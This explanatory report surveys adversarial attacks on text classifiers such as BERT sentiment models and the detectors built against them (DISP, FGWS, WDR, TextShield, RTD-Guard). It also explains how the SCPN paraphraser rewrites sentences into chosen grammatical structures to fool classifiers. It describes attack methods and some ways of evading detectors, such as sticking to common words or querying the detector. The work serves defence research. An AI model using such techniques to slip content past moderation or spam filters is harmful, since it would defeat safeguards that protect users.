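# Detecting adversarial text whose sentence structure has been changed

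## What is adversarial text, and what can a detector see?

Adversarial text is text that someone has altered so that an automatic classifier misjudges it, but its meaning stays the same to a human reader. The classifier might be a spam filter, a moderation tool, or a program that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. One defence is a detector, a separate test that flags incoming texts that look tampered with. Many detectors search for changed letters or words, so they may find little if an attacker keeps most of the words but restructures the sentence, for instance by turning a statement into a question or moving its last phrase to the front.

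*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which adding one letter changes a classifier's output. The classifier, built on the language model BERT and trained on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, correctly labels the film review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative. Changing "film" to "films" makes it label the review positive, though the review is still clearly negative to a human reader.

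The victim classifier, which many papers call the "target model", is the model that the altered text is meant to fool. Given a classifier F and an input x that F labels correctly, Morris and colleagues define an adversarial example as an altered version of x that achieves the attacker's goal and satisfies a set of constraints. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The four kinds of constraint require the new text to keep the meaning of x, stay grammatical, overlap with x at the character level, and look unaltered to a reader.

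Not every attacker needs all four. Somebody slipping an insult past a web filter may not care whether readers notice the odd spelling. A phishing email, however, has to get past the filter and then convince a person (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2024, *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*).

### Why the meaning has to stay

Fooling a classifier is trivial if the attack can change the text's meaning. TextFooler, a well-known attack program that swaps words for near-synonyms until the classifier changes its answer, once turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's answer changed from positive to negative, which is arguably correct for the new wording.

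Strictly, an adversarial change must preserve the text's correct label, and preserving its meaning is a proxy for that. If the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English, for example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. For film reviews, preserving the meaning is a good enough proxy.

The direct way to check whether a change preserves meaning is to ask people. Morris and colleagues had judges rate this from 1 to 5, and proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the minimum. The output of two word-swapping programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, averaged 3.28 and 2.70. People can't rate every change during an attack, so an attack program typically relies on a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector of numbers. The program accepts a change only if the vectors for the old and new sentences are close enough.

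Morris and colleagues then tightened those thresholds until the ratings came out at about 4, and added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The strict thresholds probably threw out some sound attacks too, but such a large drop suggests that many of the original "successes" had changed what the text said. This is a reason for caution about the claim in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) that current attacks often succeed more than 90% of the time with the meaning intact.

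Restructured sentences need the same check. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that rewrites a sentence into a chosen grammatical form. To test whether its attacks were valid, crowd workers labelled the rewritten texts afresh. On film reviews, 77.1% of the successful attacks were valid, compared with 68.1% for back-translation, which paraphrases a text by translating it into another language and back. Nearly a quarter of the program's successful attacks on reviews were therefore invalid, and a detector tested on such a collection may get credit for flagging sentences that the paraphraser had broken.

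### From letters to whole sentences

Researchers usually sort attacks by the size of the unit they change. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations* (Liu, Dras and Zhang, 2022) shows one film review altered at four levels. The original opens "This is a story of two misfits who don't stand a chance alone" and then calls the pair magnificent together. Each alteration flips the label from positive to negative.

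| Level | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Letters inside words | "story" becomes "sotry", "misfits" becomes "misifts" |
| Word | Single words, for near-synonyms | "story" becomes "conte", "magnificent" becomes "opulent" |
| Phrase | Wording and grammatical form | "Why don't you have two misfits who don't stand a chance alone" |
| Sentence | A whole string of words, added at the end | "ready south hundred at size expected worked whose turn poor" |

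(The phrase-level version is not a great paraphrase. A statement about a film has become a question to nobody in particular.)

Papers use the names of the levels differently. Liu and colleagues classify the program by Iyyer and colleagues as "phrase", while Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, classify it as "sentence". In *Modeling the Attack* (2025), the sentence level includes paraphrasing, changing tense, and reordering, splitting or fusing sentences.

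The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) draws a more useful distinction. Attacks that modify individual words or characters preserve the document's grammatical structure, while paraphrases can change it. Morris and colleagues make the same distinction by the constraints attackers work under. Attackers who swap synonyms try to make only a few edits, while those who paraphrase drop that limit but still try to preserve meaning and grammar and avoid looking suspicious. A structure-changing paraphrase keeps the meaning but alters the grammatical structure or the order of clauses.

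Researchers study sentence-level attacks much less than word swaps. Tonni and colleagues leave them out of their experiments, partly because TextAttack, a standard toolkit for generating attacks, does not offer them. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) excludes them, arguing that the changes are generally large and people can perceive them. That reason seems weak, because even a large change can be hard to notice when the reader has only a fluent paraphrase and no original to compare it with.

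### Trees, templates and the word "syntactic"

Linguists describe the structure of a sentence as a tree. Iyyer and colleagues use the sentence "She drove home.", whose tree looks like this:

```
S
├── NP
│   └── PRP   She
├── VP
│   ├── VBD   drove
│   └── NP
│       └── NN   home
└── .
```

S stands for the sentence, NP for a noun phrase and VP for a verb phrase. The labels next to the words are parts of speech: personal pronoun (PRP), past-tense verb (VBD) and noun (NN). A parse template keeps only the top two levels of the tree. Ignoring the full stop, the template here is S → NP VP, a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. "The committee rejected the proposal" has the same template, although it shares no words with the first sentence.

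A program can therefore rewrite a sentence to fit a template. The program by Iyyer and colleagues used a template that begins with a prepositional phrase to rewrite the review "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". The victim classifier judged the original correctly but got the rewrite wrong.

"Syntactic" means "concerning grammatical structure" in that work and in the rest of this report. Other authors use the word for nearly the opposite. The "syntactical adversarial attacks" in *DAMASHA* (2025) include misspellings, look-alike letters and invisible characters. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) likewise calls character-level attacks "syntactic" and word-level attacks "semantic", and reports that semantic attacks are harder to detect. Its experiment did not test restructured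 sentences, because its nine attacks insert, delete, swap or substitute words and characters. A reader who takes "syntactic" there in its grammatical sense would wrongly conclude that the experiment found restructured sentences easier to detect.

### How far apart are two texts?

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. In the textbook chapter *Regular Expressions, Tokenization, Edit Distance*, the distance from "intention" to "execution" is 5 edits, or 8 if each substitution counts as a deletion plus an insertion. Edit distance can also be measured in whole words instead of letters.

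Jaccard overlap ignores order. It divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in either of them, so 1 means the same vocabulary and 0 means nothing in common. The lecture slides *Text similarity* (2014) list word order among the problems with measures of this kind, and the two film reviews above show why:

| Change | Edit distance in words | Jaccard overlap |
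|---|---|---|
| "film" to "films" | 1 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| "there is no pleasure…" to "in watching the child suffer…" | 9 | 8/10 = 0.8 |

The restructured review has an edit distance of nine from its original, the largest possible between two nine-word sentences. By this measure, it is as far from the original as a completely unrelated sentence of the same length. But restructuring the review changed its vocabulary no more than adding one "s" did.

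### One text, and no original

Both of those measures need a pair of texts, but a detector has only one. As Colombo and colleagues describe it, a detector computes a score for a single input and outputs 1 (altered) or 0 (clean) depending on which side of a threshold the score falls. It does not use the original text, which in most realistic settings only the attacker has ever had.

Detection also differs from the other main defence, which *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022) calls robustness enhancement. In robustness enhancement, the defender strengthens the victim classifier so that it classifies adversarial text correctly, without having to identify which inputs are attacks.

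A detector has no original to compare the text with, so it has to infer tampering from traces, some of which are in the text itself. Spell-checkers do well against character-level attacks because these leave misspellings, but they fail against word swaps that leave the language correct. Many swaps, though, introduce grammatical errors that a detector can look for. Morris and colleagues ran a grammar checker over 3,115 reviews before and after alteration, and cases of "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 to 294.

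A detector with access to the victim classifier can also look for traces of an attack by deleting, masking or replacing words and measuring how the classifier reacts. Tuck and Verma, for example, mask influential words one at a time and record how much the model's internal encoding of the text changes.

Ordinary writing also contains rare words, mistakes and clumsy sentences, and Tuck and Verma say the basic difficulty of the field is separating malicious edits from this natural variation. Human readers struggle with it too. Morris and colleagues showed judges a shuffled mix of real reviews and TextFooler's altered versions. The judges were right 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy fell to 58.8% when the attack had to obey the stricter constraints.

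Tonni and colleagues reprint some of the individual votes. One altered review differed from its original only in having "singular" in place of "special", and nine out of ten judges thought a human had written it, the same number as for the original. Another review, about a "formula family tearjerker", was genuine, but five out of ten judges thought a computer had altered it.

### Scoring a detector

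Suppose 1,000 reviews arrive and an attacker has altered 100 of them. A detector flags 120, of which 80 really are altered.

- Precision is the share of flagged texts that deserved it: 80/120, or 67%.
- Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of altered texts that the detector caught: 80/100, or 80%.
- The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean, which Hockenmaier, in *CS447 Natural Language Processing*, writes as 2PR/(P + R). Here it comes to about 73 on a scale of 0 to 100.
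- The false positive rate is the share of unaltered texts that the detector wrongly flagged: 40/900, or 4.4%.

Precision and F1 depend heavily on how common attacks are. If the same detector checked 100,000 reviews, of which 100 were altered, it would still catch about 80 of the altered ones, but it would also flag about 4,400 clean ones, so fewer than two in a hundred flags would be correct. This problem doesn't show up in test sets with equal numbers of altered and clean texts, which Tuck and Verma use.

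One remedy is to measure how much the detector catches at a fixed false positive rate. To fix the rate at 1%, the tester raises the threshold until the detector flags only 9 of the 900 clean reviews. If 55 of the 100 altered reviews still score above the threshold, the true positive rate at 1% false positives is 55%.

Colombo and colleagues fix the true positive rate at 90% and measure the false positive rate. Their best detector had an average AUROC of 93.4, which means it ranks a random altered text as more suspicious than a random clean one about 93% of the time. To catch 90% of attacks, it had to flag 29% of the clean texts.

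## How do edit-based detectors find altered words?

An edit-based detector looks for individual altered words, usually by making its own changes to the text and checking how the victim classifier responds. The best-known methods date from 2019 to 2023 and differ mainly in which words they test and which responses they treat as suspicious.

### DISP: label each word, then repair it

DISP ("learning to discriminate perturbations") checks a text token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To train it, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, damaged texts themselves with typos and word swaps, so they knew the right answer for every token. BERT turns each token i into a vector T_i that also reflects the surrounding words. A simple classifier then assigns the token to class 0 (untouched)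 or class 1 (altered):

```
r_i = argmax_c (w_c · T_i + b_c)        c = 0 or 1
```

Training sets the weights w_c and b_c, and "argmax" picks the class with the higher score. Any token with r_i = 1 is suspicious.

DISP uses a second model to predict a replacement for each suspicious token. The model masks the token, computes a context vector from the two tokens on either side, and multiplies that vector by a learned matrix to estimate the missing word's vector (e_i = T_i W). DISP then inserts the word whose vector is nearest to the estimate and passes the repaired text to the victim classifier.

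The classifier can be right even if the replacement isn't the original word. DISP changed a misspelt "original artist" to "imaginative artist", and the classifier labelled the review correctly. Zhou and colleagues assume that a word of similar meaning is good enough, but in another review with three typos, DISP replaced a misspelt "funny" with "silly", and the classifier labelled the positive review negative.

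DISP detects typos much better than word swaps. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, its F1 score for identifying altered tokens was between 89 and 93 for the three kinds of typo, but 51 when the attack replaced words with others that had similar vectors. On the longer IMDb reviews, its score for these word swaps was only 20. DISP still raised the victim classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 93.5%, close to the 94.3% the classifier scored on clean text, even though DISP mostly marked the wrong words. Perhaps the attacks were so fragile that almost any change to the text broke them.

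### FGWS: swap rare words for common ones

Frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS) relies on the fact that synonym attacks tend to replace words with rarer ones. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) measured this on several attacks, including PWWS, which takes its synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. On IMDb, the words that PWWS replaced had a mean log frequency of 6.9 in the training data, compared with 4.4 for the substitutes, or roughly 1,000 occurrences compared with 80.

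FGWS takes every word whose log frequency is below a threshold δ and looks up its candidates, which are its WordNet synonyms plus a few words with similar vectors. It puts in the most frequent candidate, provided that this is more common than the word already there. Call the incoming text X, the rewritten text X′, and the classifier's confidence in the label it gave X simply p. The decision rule is:

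```
flag X if  p(X) − p(X′) > γ
```

Mozes and colleagues set γ so that the detector flags at most 10% of clean validation texts.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A classifier labels "The cast is excellent and the story is clever" as positive. An attacker changes it to "The cast is estimable and the story is adroit", and the classifier now labels it negative with a confidence of 0.71. Let δ be 4 and γ be 0.15.

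| Word | Log frequency (illustrative) | Below δ? | FGWS puts in |
|---|---|---|---|
| cast | 7.1 | no | |
| estimable | 1.1 | yes | good (9.6) |
| story | 8.5 | no | |
| adroit | 1.4 | yes | clever (6.2) |

The rewritten text is "The cast is good and the story is clever". The classifier's confidence in "negative" falls by 0.67 to 0.04, so FGWS flags the review. The replacement "good" was close enough to the original "excellent" for FGWS to detect the change. Suppose an honest reviewer had written "The cast is luminous and the story is clever", which the classifier rates positive with 0.96 confidence. FGWS might change "luminous" to "bright", which lowers the confidence to 0.93. This drop of 0.03 is well under the threshold, so the review passes.

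Mozes and colleagues give a real example. PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which moved the classifier from 99.9% positive to 56.3% negative. FGWS restored both original words. DISP changed "impertinent" to "little", left "odoriferous" alone, and needlessly changed "a" to "the". The classifier still returned to a positive label, at 79.3%.

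When the attacks targeted RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, FGWS had F1 scores between 82.3 and 91.4 on IMDb, and DISP had scores between 73.6 and 89.0. The gap was smaller on SST-2, where FGWS scored higher than DISP on two attacks, the same on one and lower on one.

The obvious way to evade FGWS is to use only common words. In preliminary experiments, Mozes and colleagues limited attacks to substitutes as frequent as the original words, and the attacks became much weaker because they had fewer words to choose from. But *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) found FGWS less effective when attack programs could query the detector as well as the classifier. With FGWS in place, the classifier's accuracy on attacked news items was between 43% and 51%, not much better than with no defence. That classifier was a fairly simple convolutional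 network, which may be easier to fool with common words than RoBERTa.

### Randomized Substitution and Vote: shake the whole text

Wang and colleagues proposed a method that changes words at random instead of trying to locate the altered ones. They reasoned that an attack's substitutions work as a combination, so random changes should break it. When they tested this by masking 40% of the words in news items, the classifier still labeled more than 90% of the clean items correctly and recovered the correct label for about half of the altered ones.

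Randomized Substitution and Vote uses synonyms instead of masks, because masking too many words destroys the meaning. It leaves the most common words alone, samples 60% of the rest of a short text (80% for long reviews), and gives each sampled word a random synonym. It does this 25 times. The classifier then produces logits, its raw scores for each label, for every variant, and the detector adds them up:

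```
flag x if  argmax f(x) ≠ argmax [ f(x_1) + f(x_2) + … + f(x_25) ]
```

Here f(x) is the list of logits for the incoming text, and x_1 to x_25 are the variants. If the result of the vote differs from the classifier's original answer, the detector treats the text as suspicious and uses the result as the corrected label.

Individual variants can make little sense. In one variant of a news item about a browser flaw, "puts users at risk" became "blue users at risk", but the vote still classified the item as science and technology. With BERT as the victim model, the voting method's average F1 was 92.1 on AG News, 96.5 on IMDb and 93.0 on Yahoo! Answers, compared with 87.1, 91.8 and 88.8 for FGWS and below 80 on all three for DISP. The voting method also remained effective when the attacker could query it, with the classifier's accuracy between 81% and 89%. Wang and colleagues think the randomness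 makes it hard for an attack program to find a working combination.

### WDR: remove one word at a time

Word-level differential reaction (WDR), the method in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, tests every word separately. It replaces a word x_i with an "unknown" token and measures how far ahead the classifier's original label y* still is:

```
WDR(x_i) = (logit of y* without x_i) − (highest logit of any other label without x_i)
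```

The score is positive if the label stays the same without that word and negative if it flips. In one example, the attack altered a hostile review that called a film "the worst trash I have ever seen" and "a sick joke". Changing "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly" was enough to make the classifier label the review positive.

| Removed from the original | Score | Removed from the altered text | Score |
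|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6.89 | nothing | 4.02 |
| "worst" | 3.43 | "tough" | −3.64 |
| "sick" | 6.76 | "silly" | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | "absolutely" | 0.79 |

Even removing "worst" from the original leaves a comfortable margin, but removing either of the attacker's words from the altered text restores the correct label. Removing "absolutely" (last row), which the attacker didn't change, hardly affects the original but nearly flips the label of the altered text.

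WDR sorts the scores by size and pads the list with zeros to a fixed length. A learned classifier g, made of small decision trees, turns the list into a probability of attack:

```
flag x if  g(sorted WDR scores) > 0.5
```

Lowering that cut-off to 0.15 raised the share of attacks caught on IMDb from 95.2% to 98.4%, but it also raised false positives from 10.5% to 17.7%.

The first three scores in the list influence g most. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* explains this by noting that two or three substitutions are usually enough to fool a classifier. Short texts are harder to check because the label of an unaltered one-line review may also depend on one or two words, so removing them affects the classifier's output just as removing an attacker's words would. On Rotten Tomatoes, the F1 against PWWS was only 74 to 76, compared with more than 91 on IMDb and AG News. WDR also needs one run of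 the classifier per word, which is slow for long documents.

### TextShield: learn from each word's saliency

The saliency of a word is a measure of how strongly the classifier's output depends on it. The simplest version is a gradient:

```
r_i = ∂F_y(X) / ∂w_i
```

F_y(X) is the classifier's confidence in its predicted label y, and w_i is the vector of word i. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *TextShield* that an attack guided by gradients makes its largest changes to the words with the highest saliency. They argue that saliency should therefore help expose an attack.

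Their detector computes saliency in four ways: the plain gradient (VG), a variant that keeps only positive gradients (GBP), one that compares the text with a neutral input (LRP), and one that adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one (IG). Each set of scores goes into its own LSTM, a neural network for sequences, which makes a prediction z. A linear layer L combines the four:

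```
z = argmax L( [z_VG, z_GBP, z_LRP, z_IG] )
flag X if z = 1
```

Shen and colleagues trained the detector on some attacks and tested it on a different one, which is fairer than using the same attack for both. When the detector flags a text, a separate corrector replaces the most salient words with their most frequent synonyms, much as FGWS does.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, describe a weakness of using gradients to find altered words. The words with large gradients are often the attacker's in an altered text, but in a clean text they are the words that carry the meaning, such as the adjectives in a film review. Zhu and colleagues tested GradMask, a detector that masks high-gradient words and measures the change in the classifier's confidence. Masking more words damaged clean reviews and increased false positives. TextShield may be less prone to this problem because it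 learns from the pattern of scores and doesn't mask any words.

### What has to be true of the attack

These methods rely on three assumptions: the attacker changed only a few words, each changed word leaves its own trace, and undoing the changes restores the correct label. Judging by their decision rules, only DISP and WDR need all three.

| Method | Few words changed | Each leaves a trace | Undoing restores the label |
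|---|---|---|---|
| DISP | needed | needed | needed |
| FGWS | | needed (rarity) | needed |
| Randomized Substitution and Vote | | | needed |
| WDR | needed | needed | needed |
| TextShield's detector | | needed (saliency) | |

WDR works well only when few words are altered, because it removes one word at a time. If ten altered words together cause a wrong label, removing any one of them may not change the label. DISP predicts a missing word from its neighbours, so it is less accurate when the neighbours are altered too. FGWS, in contrast, replaces every rare word it finds, however many there are. Randomized Substitution and Vote was designed for texts with a few swapped words, but it doesn't need the number to be small, since it replaces most of the words anyway. It still works only if replacing words with synonyms breaks the attack.

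Much of the trace seems to come from clumsy attacks, so a detector that catches "impertinent odoriferous" is partly detecting bad writing. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined 26,600 words that PWWS had swapped in news items. Only 20.2% of the substitutes were synonyms in the sense the sentence required, and 75.4% were synonyms of some other sense. "Recommend" can mean "urge", but not in "I highly recommend it".

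Zhu and colleagues tested detectors against both ordinary TextFooler and a stricter version by Morris and colleagues. With the stricter version, the F1 of FGWS fell from 85.7 to 74.5 on AG News and from 87.1 to 80.6 on IMDb, while that of WDR went from 93.8 to 94.1 on AG News. The strict attack rarely succeeds, so these figures may rest on fewer texts, but the difference makes sense. FGWS looks for rare words, and a well-chosen synonym needn't be rare. WDR looks at how words affect the classifier's output, which the synonym still has to change for the attack to succeed.

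Words the attacker left alone may also carry a trace of the attack. When Tuck and Verma masked each of a text's 20 most influential words in turn, the average cosine distance between the encodings with and without the masked word was 0.028 for altered texts and 0.014 for clean ones. With 20 random words, the distances were almost the same, at 0.026 and 0.013. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 20 random words from a 40-word news item will include some of the attacker's. But it fits the behaviour of "absolutely" in the hostile review, and suggests that an altered text is fragile throughout. Choosing words by their gradients still helps. Against word substitution, Tuck and Verma's detector was 76% to 92% accurate with words chosen this way and 61% to 85% accurate with random ones.

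### Scores on word substitution

Shen and colleagues compared their saliency detector with FGWS and WDR on AG News, IMDb and Yelp reviews, using four word-substitution attacks and BERT as the nominal victim. The table compares these results, which date from 2021 to 2023, with Zhu and colleagues' retest, which used the same datasets but a different mix of four attacks.

| Detector | F1 in Shen and colleagues | F1 in Zhu and colleagues |
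|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 68.6–91.2 | 72.3–90.7 |
| WDR | 85.7–95.9 | 91.1–96.2 |
| TextShield's detector | 89.9–97.5 | not tested |
| RTD-Guard | | 93.0–97.1 |

The scores in the older comparison are not fully comparable, because Shen and colleagues ran their own detector but copied the scores for FGWS and WDR from earlier papers. The lowest FGWS score, 68.6, also appears in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, where the victim was DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. The range of 68.6 to 91.2 also overstates how well FGWS performs, because the comparison leaves out BAE, an attack that uses BERT to pick substitutes that suit the context. Against BAE, *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* reports an F1 for FGWS of 65.6 on IMDb, 55.8 on AG News and 29.4 on Rotten Tomatoes.

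Outside tests of TextShield are less favourable than its own. Tuck and Verma could not find the official code, so they rebuilt the detector from its description and ran it on two newer victim models, where its accuracy against word substitution was between 73% and 92%. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, and a rebuilt detector may be worse than the real one, but the gap is large enough to treat TextShield's reported F1 of 97.5 with caution. For FGWS, *RedHerring Attack* (2025) reports an accuracy of 80% to 90% across four datasets, in line with the original results. In the same test, WDR did well on AG News, but its scores varied on the other datasets.

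### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Newer edit-based detectors keep the same basic procedure and use better language models to carry it out. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, mask each word in turn and let a masked language model, trained to fill gaps in ordinary text, suggest k replacements. For a text of n words, this gives n × k refilled versions:

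```
S = (number of refilled versions whose label differs) / (n × k)
flag x if  S > τ
```

The language model is meant to change an altered text back towards normal language, which the classifier labels correctly, while leaving a normal text mostly unchanged. Testing every word takes a lot of computation, so a second version of the method uses gradients to skip the unimportant ones.

Tuck and Verma feed the cosine distances and the importance of each word into a learned detector. It usually handles attacks that were not in its training data. The one large exception came after training on misspellings, when its F1 was 0.94 on misspellings but 0.65 on BERT-Attack, which replaces whole words with others that fit the context. The patterns it learned from misspellings evidently transferred poorly to well-chosen substitutions.

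RTD-Guard, from March 2026, combines the word-labelling of DISP with a test much like that of FGWS. Zhu and colleagues noticed that somebody had already trained a model for the first half of the job. The language model ELECTRA learns by a kind of game in which one network replaces about 15% of the tokens in a text with plausible alternatives, and a second network has to say which tokens are replacements. RTD-Guard takes this second network as it is, with no extra training, and masks the five tokens that look most like replacements. With p again standing for confidence in the original label, and X_m for the masked text, the rule is:

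```
flag X if  [p(X) − p(X_m)]² > 0.09
```

That is a change in confidence of more than 0.3. In one news item about an email scam, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier's label switched from science and technology to world news. RTD-Guard masked most of the new phrase, along with an unaltered "chief" elsewhere in the item, and the label switched back with a confidence of 0.96. In clean text, the tokens that look most out of place tend to be names and rare terms, and masking them does little harm.

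RTD-Guard runs the victim classifier only twice per text and needs no examples of attacks. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, it had the best F1 in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and attack. It checked 2,444 news items in 35 seconds, compared with 78 seconds for FGWS and 384 for WDR.

All 12 of those combinations involve swapped words. Zhu and colleagues left out sentence-level attacks, saying that they rarely succeed and preserve meaning poorly. But the two papers they cite for this are about universal attacks, which look for one string of words that will fool a classifier when added to almost any input. Paraphrasing a sentence is very different, so these papers provide little evidence of how well a paraphrase would do against RTD-Guard.

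## How does a program rewrite a sentence into a chosen structure?

Testing a detector on restructured text takes thousands of sentences. A common source is SCPN (syntactically controlled paraphrase network), a template-based program by Iyyer and colleagues. Earlier programs used handwritten grammar rules and could produce only a few sentence structures. SCPN learned from millions of examples, so it can attempt any structure a parser can describe, though the results are uneven.

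### Training on accidental changes of structure

A network that restructures sentences has to learn from pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different grammar. No large public collection of paraphrased sentences existed at the time, so Iyyer and colleagues used ParaNMT-50M, which contains over 50 million pairs made by back-translation. Each pair starts with an English sentence that already has a Czech translation. A program translates the Czech back into English, producing a second English sentence that usually means the same as the first. Many of the pairs happen to differ in structure, although the process isn't designed to change it.

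Nobody could label all those changes by hand, so an automatic parser did it. Call the original sentence s₁, its back-translated version s₂, and their parses p₁ and p₂. The training task is then:

```
input:   s₁ and p₂
output:  s₂
```

The network receives a sentence and the parse of the target sentence, without the target's words, and has to produce the target sentence. The parse is a string of labels and brackets. For "She drove home." the string is `(S(NP(PRP))(VP(VBD)(NP(NN)))(.))`.

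Iyyer and colleagues also trained on every pair in reverse, from s₂ to s₁, so that SCPN wouldn't learn only the patterns typical of the translation program's output. They had so much text to parse that they chose a faster but less accurate parser, so some of the labels are wrong.

### What the decoder sees at each step

SCPN has one LSTM that turns the words of the source sentence into vectors and another that does the same for the symbols of the target parse. A third, the decoder, writes the paraphrase one token at a time. At step t it computes a new internal state h_t, from which it predicts the next token:

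```
h_t = LSTM([w_{t−1}; a_t; z_t])
```

Here w_{t−1} is the vector of the previous word, a_t is a summary of the source sentence, and z_t is a summary of the target parse. The semicolons mean that the three vectors are joined end to end. An ordinary paraphraser of the period used only w_{t−1} and a_t.

Both summaries are weighted averages, and the decoder works out new weights at every step (this is what "attention" means). For the parse, the weight of symbol j depends on a score:

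```
score(j) = h_{t−1}ᵀ W g_j
```

The vector g_j represents symbol j, h_{t−1} is the decoder's previous state, and W is a matrix learned in training. Symbols with high scores contribute most to z_t. A parse string can contain hundreds of symbols, too many to fit into one fixed vector. Attention lets the decoder focus on the part of the tree it is currently filling with words. The decoder can also copy a word directly from the source sentence.

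Iyyer and colleagues trained a version without z_t to check what it contributes. This version mostly kept the input's grammar and changed a few words, and 38.6% of its outputs had exactly the same template as the input.

### From a template to a full parse

A user can supply a template, which contains only the top two levels of the parse tree, much more easily than the full parse of a sentence that doesn't exist yet. But when SCPN was given only templates, it tended to produce short, formulaic sentences that lost the meaning of the input, apparently because it relies on the full parse to determine the sentence's length and the order of its clauses.

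The solution was another network of the same design, the parse generator, which takes the parse of the original sentence and a target template and fills in the rest of the tree. For the film review about watching a child suffer, the whole process goes like this:

1. A parser analyses "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer".
2. The user picks a template that puts a prepositional phrase first: S → PP , NP VP.
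3. The parse generator expands the template into a full tree, using the original parse as a guide.
4. SCPN writes "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure".
5. Two filters decide whether to keep the result.

Iyyer and colleagues applied the 20 most common templates in ParaNMT-50M to every input. Many sentences don't fit many templates, so the researchers filtered out a paraphrase if its n-gram overlap with the original (the share of short word sequences in common) was below 0.5, or if the similarity of the two sentence vectors was below 0.7.

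The overlap filter keeps only paraphrases that share much of their wording with the original. This makes SCPN fairly good for testing how a detector responds to text changed mainly in structure, but poor for testing it against attacks that also change most of the words.

### How closely does the output follow the template?

Iyyer and colleagues parsed SCPN's output and checked whether the top two levels of the tree matched the target exactly. They matched for 64.5% of sentences when the researchers gave SCPN the true parse of the reference paraphrase, and for 51.6% when they gave it a parse from the parse generator. The generator's parses matched the template 99.9% of the time, but their lower levels can differ from those of the true parses in the order or presence of phrases. Iyyer and colleagues suspect that these differences make the decoder less accurate.

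An exact match is a strict standard, and many of the misses differed from the target by only one phrase. Uncontrolled back-translation matched the target template 11.1% of the time.

Control did not noticeably reduce quality. Crowd workers rated 100 paraphrases from each system, all with a different template from their source:

| System | Grammatical paraphrase | Ungrammatical paraphrase | Not a paraphrase |
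|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN with full parses | 63.7% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| SCPN with templates | 62.3% | 19.3% | 18.3% |
| Back-translation | 65.0% | 17.3% | 17.7% |

These are ratings after filtering, and about a fifth of the sentences still weren't paraphrases. Some failures occur because the template has too few clauses for the source sentence. In one source sentence, the speaker asks for water, says their lips are dry, and promises to try to explain. The template had space for only two clauses, so the output was "give me some water, my lips are dry", without the promise. Other failures come from parsing errors. In one source sentence, a man named Grishanov thinks that Zacharias didn't deserve to die, and is aware of the irony of his own situation. The paraphrase omits Grishanov and says instead that Zacharias is aware of the irony.

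### Fooling classifiers

The experiment tested the attack on film reviews from SST and on SICK, a task in which the classifier reads two short sentences and decides how they are related, for instance whether the first implies the second. The attack rewrote only the first sentence of each SICK pair.

SCPN tried ten random templates on each text, and the comparison system produced the text's ten most probable back-translations. A text counted as "broken" if the classifier labelled the original correctly and at least one paraphrase wrongly.

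| | SST | SICK |
|---|---|---|
| Broken by SCPN | 41.8% | 33.8% |
| Broken by back-translation | 20.2% | 20.4% |
| Successful SCPN attacks that people judged valid | 77.1% | 77.7% |
| Successful back-translations that people judged valid | 68.1% | 81.0% |
| Broken by SCPN after retraining on SCPN paraphrases | 31.4% | 19.8% |

People rejected SCPN's successes about as often on SICK as on the film reviews, so both headline rates are too high. Multiplying each rate by its validity gives a rough correction. SCPN then breaks about 32% of the reviews and 26% of the SICK pairs, compared with 14% and 17% for back-translation. SCPN is still clearly ahead, but by less on SICK, where back-translation was the more valid of the two. (The correction is probably a little too severe, since a text with several successful paraphrases needs only one valid one.)

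Even a valid adversarial example may not succeed because of structure alone. One review calls a film "moody, heartbreaking" and then describes its natural style. SCPN's paraphrase drops those two adjectives and starts at "so he's filmed in a natural, unforced style", and the classifier's answer changed from positive to negative. The new grammar or the loss of the adjectives may have caused the change, and a breakage rate doesn't show which.

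Unlike TextFooler, SCPN had no feedback from the victim model, but ten random restructurings were enough to make the model misclassify two in five reviews.

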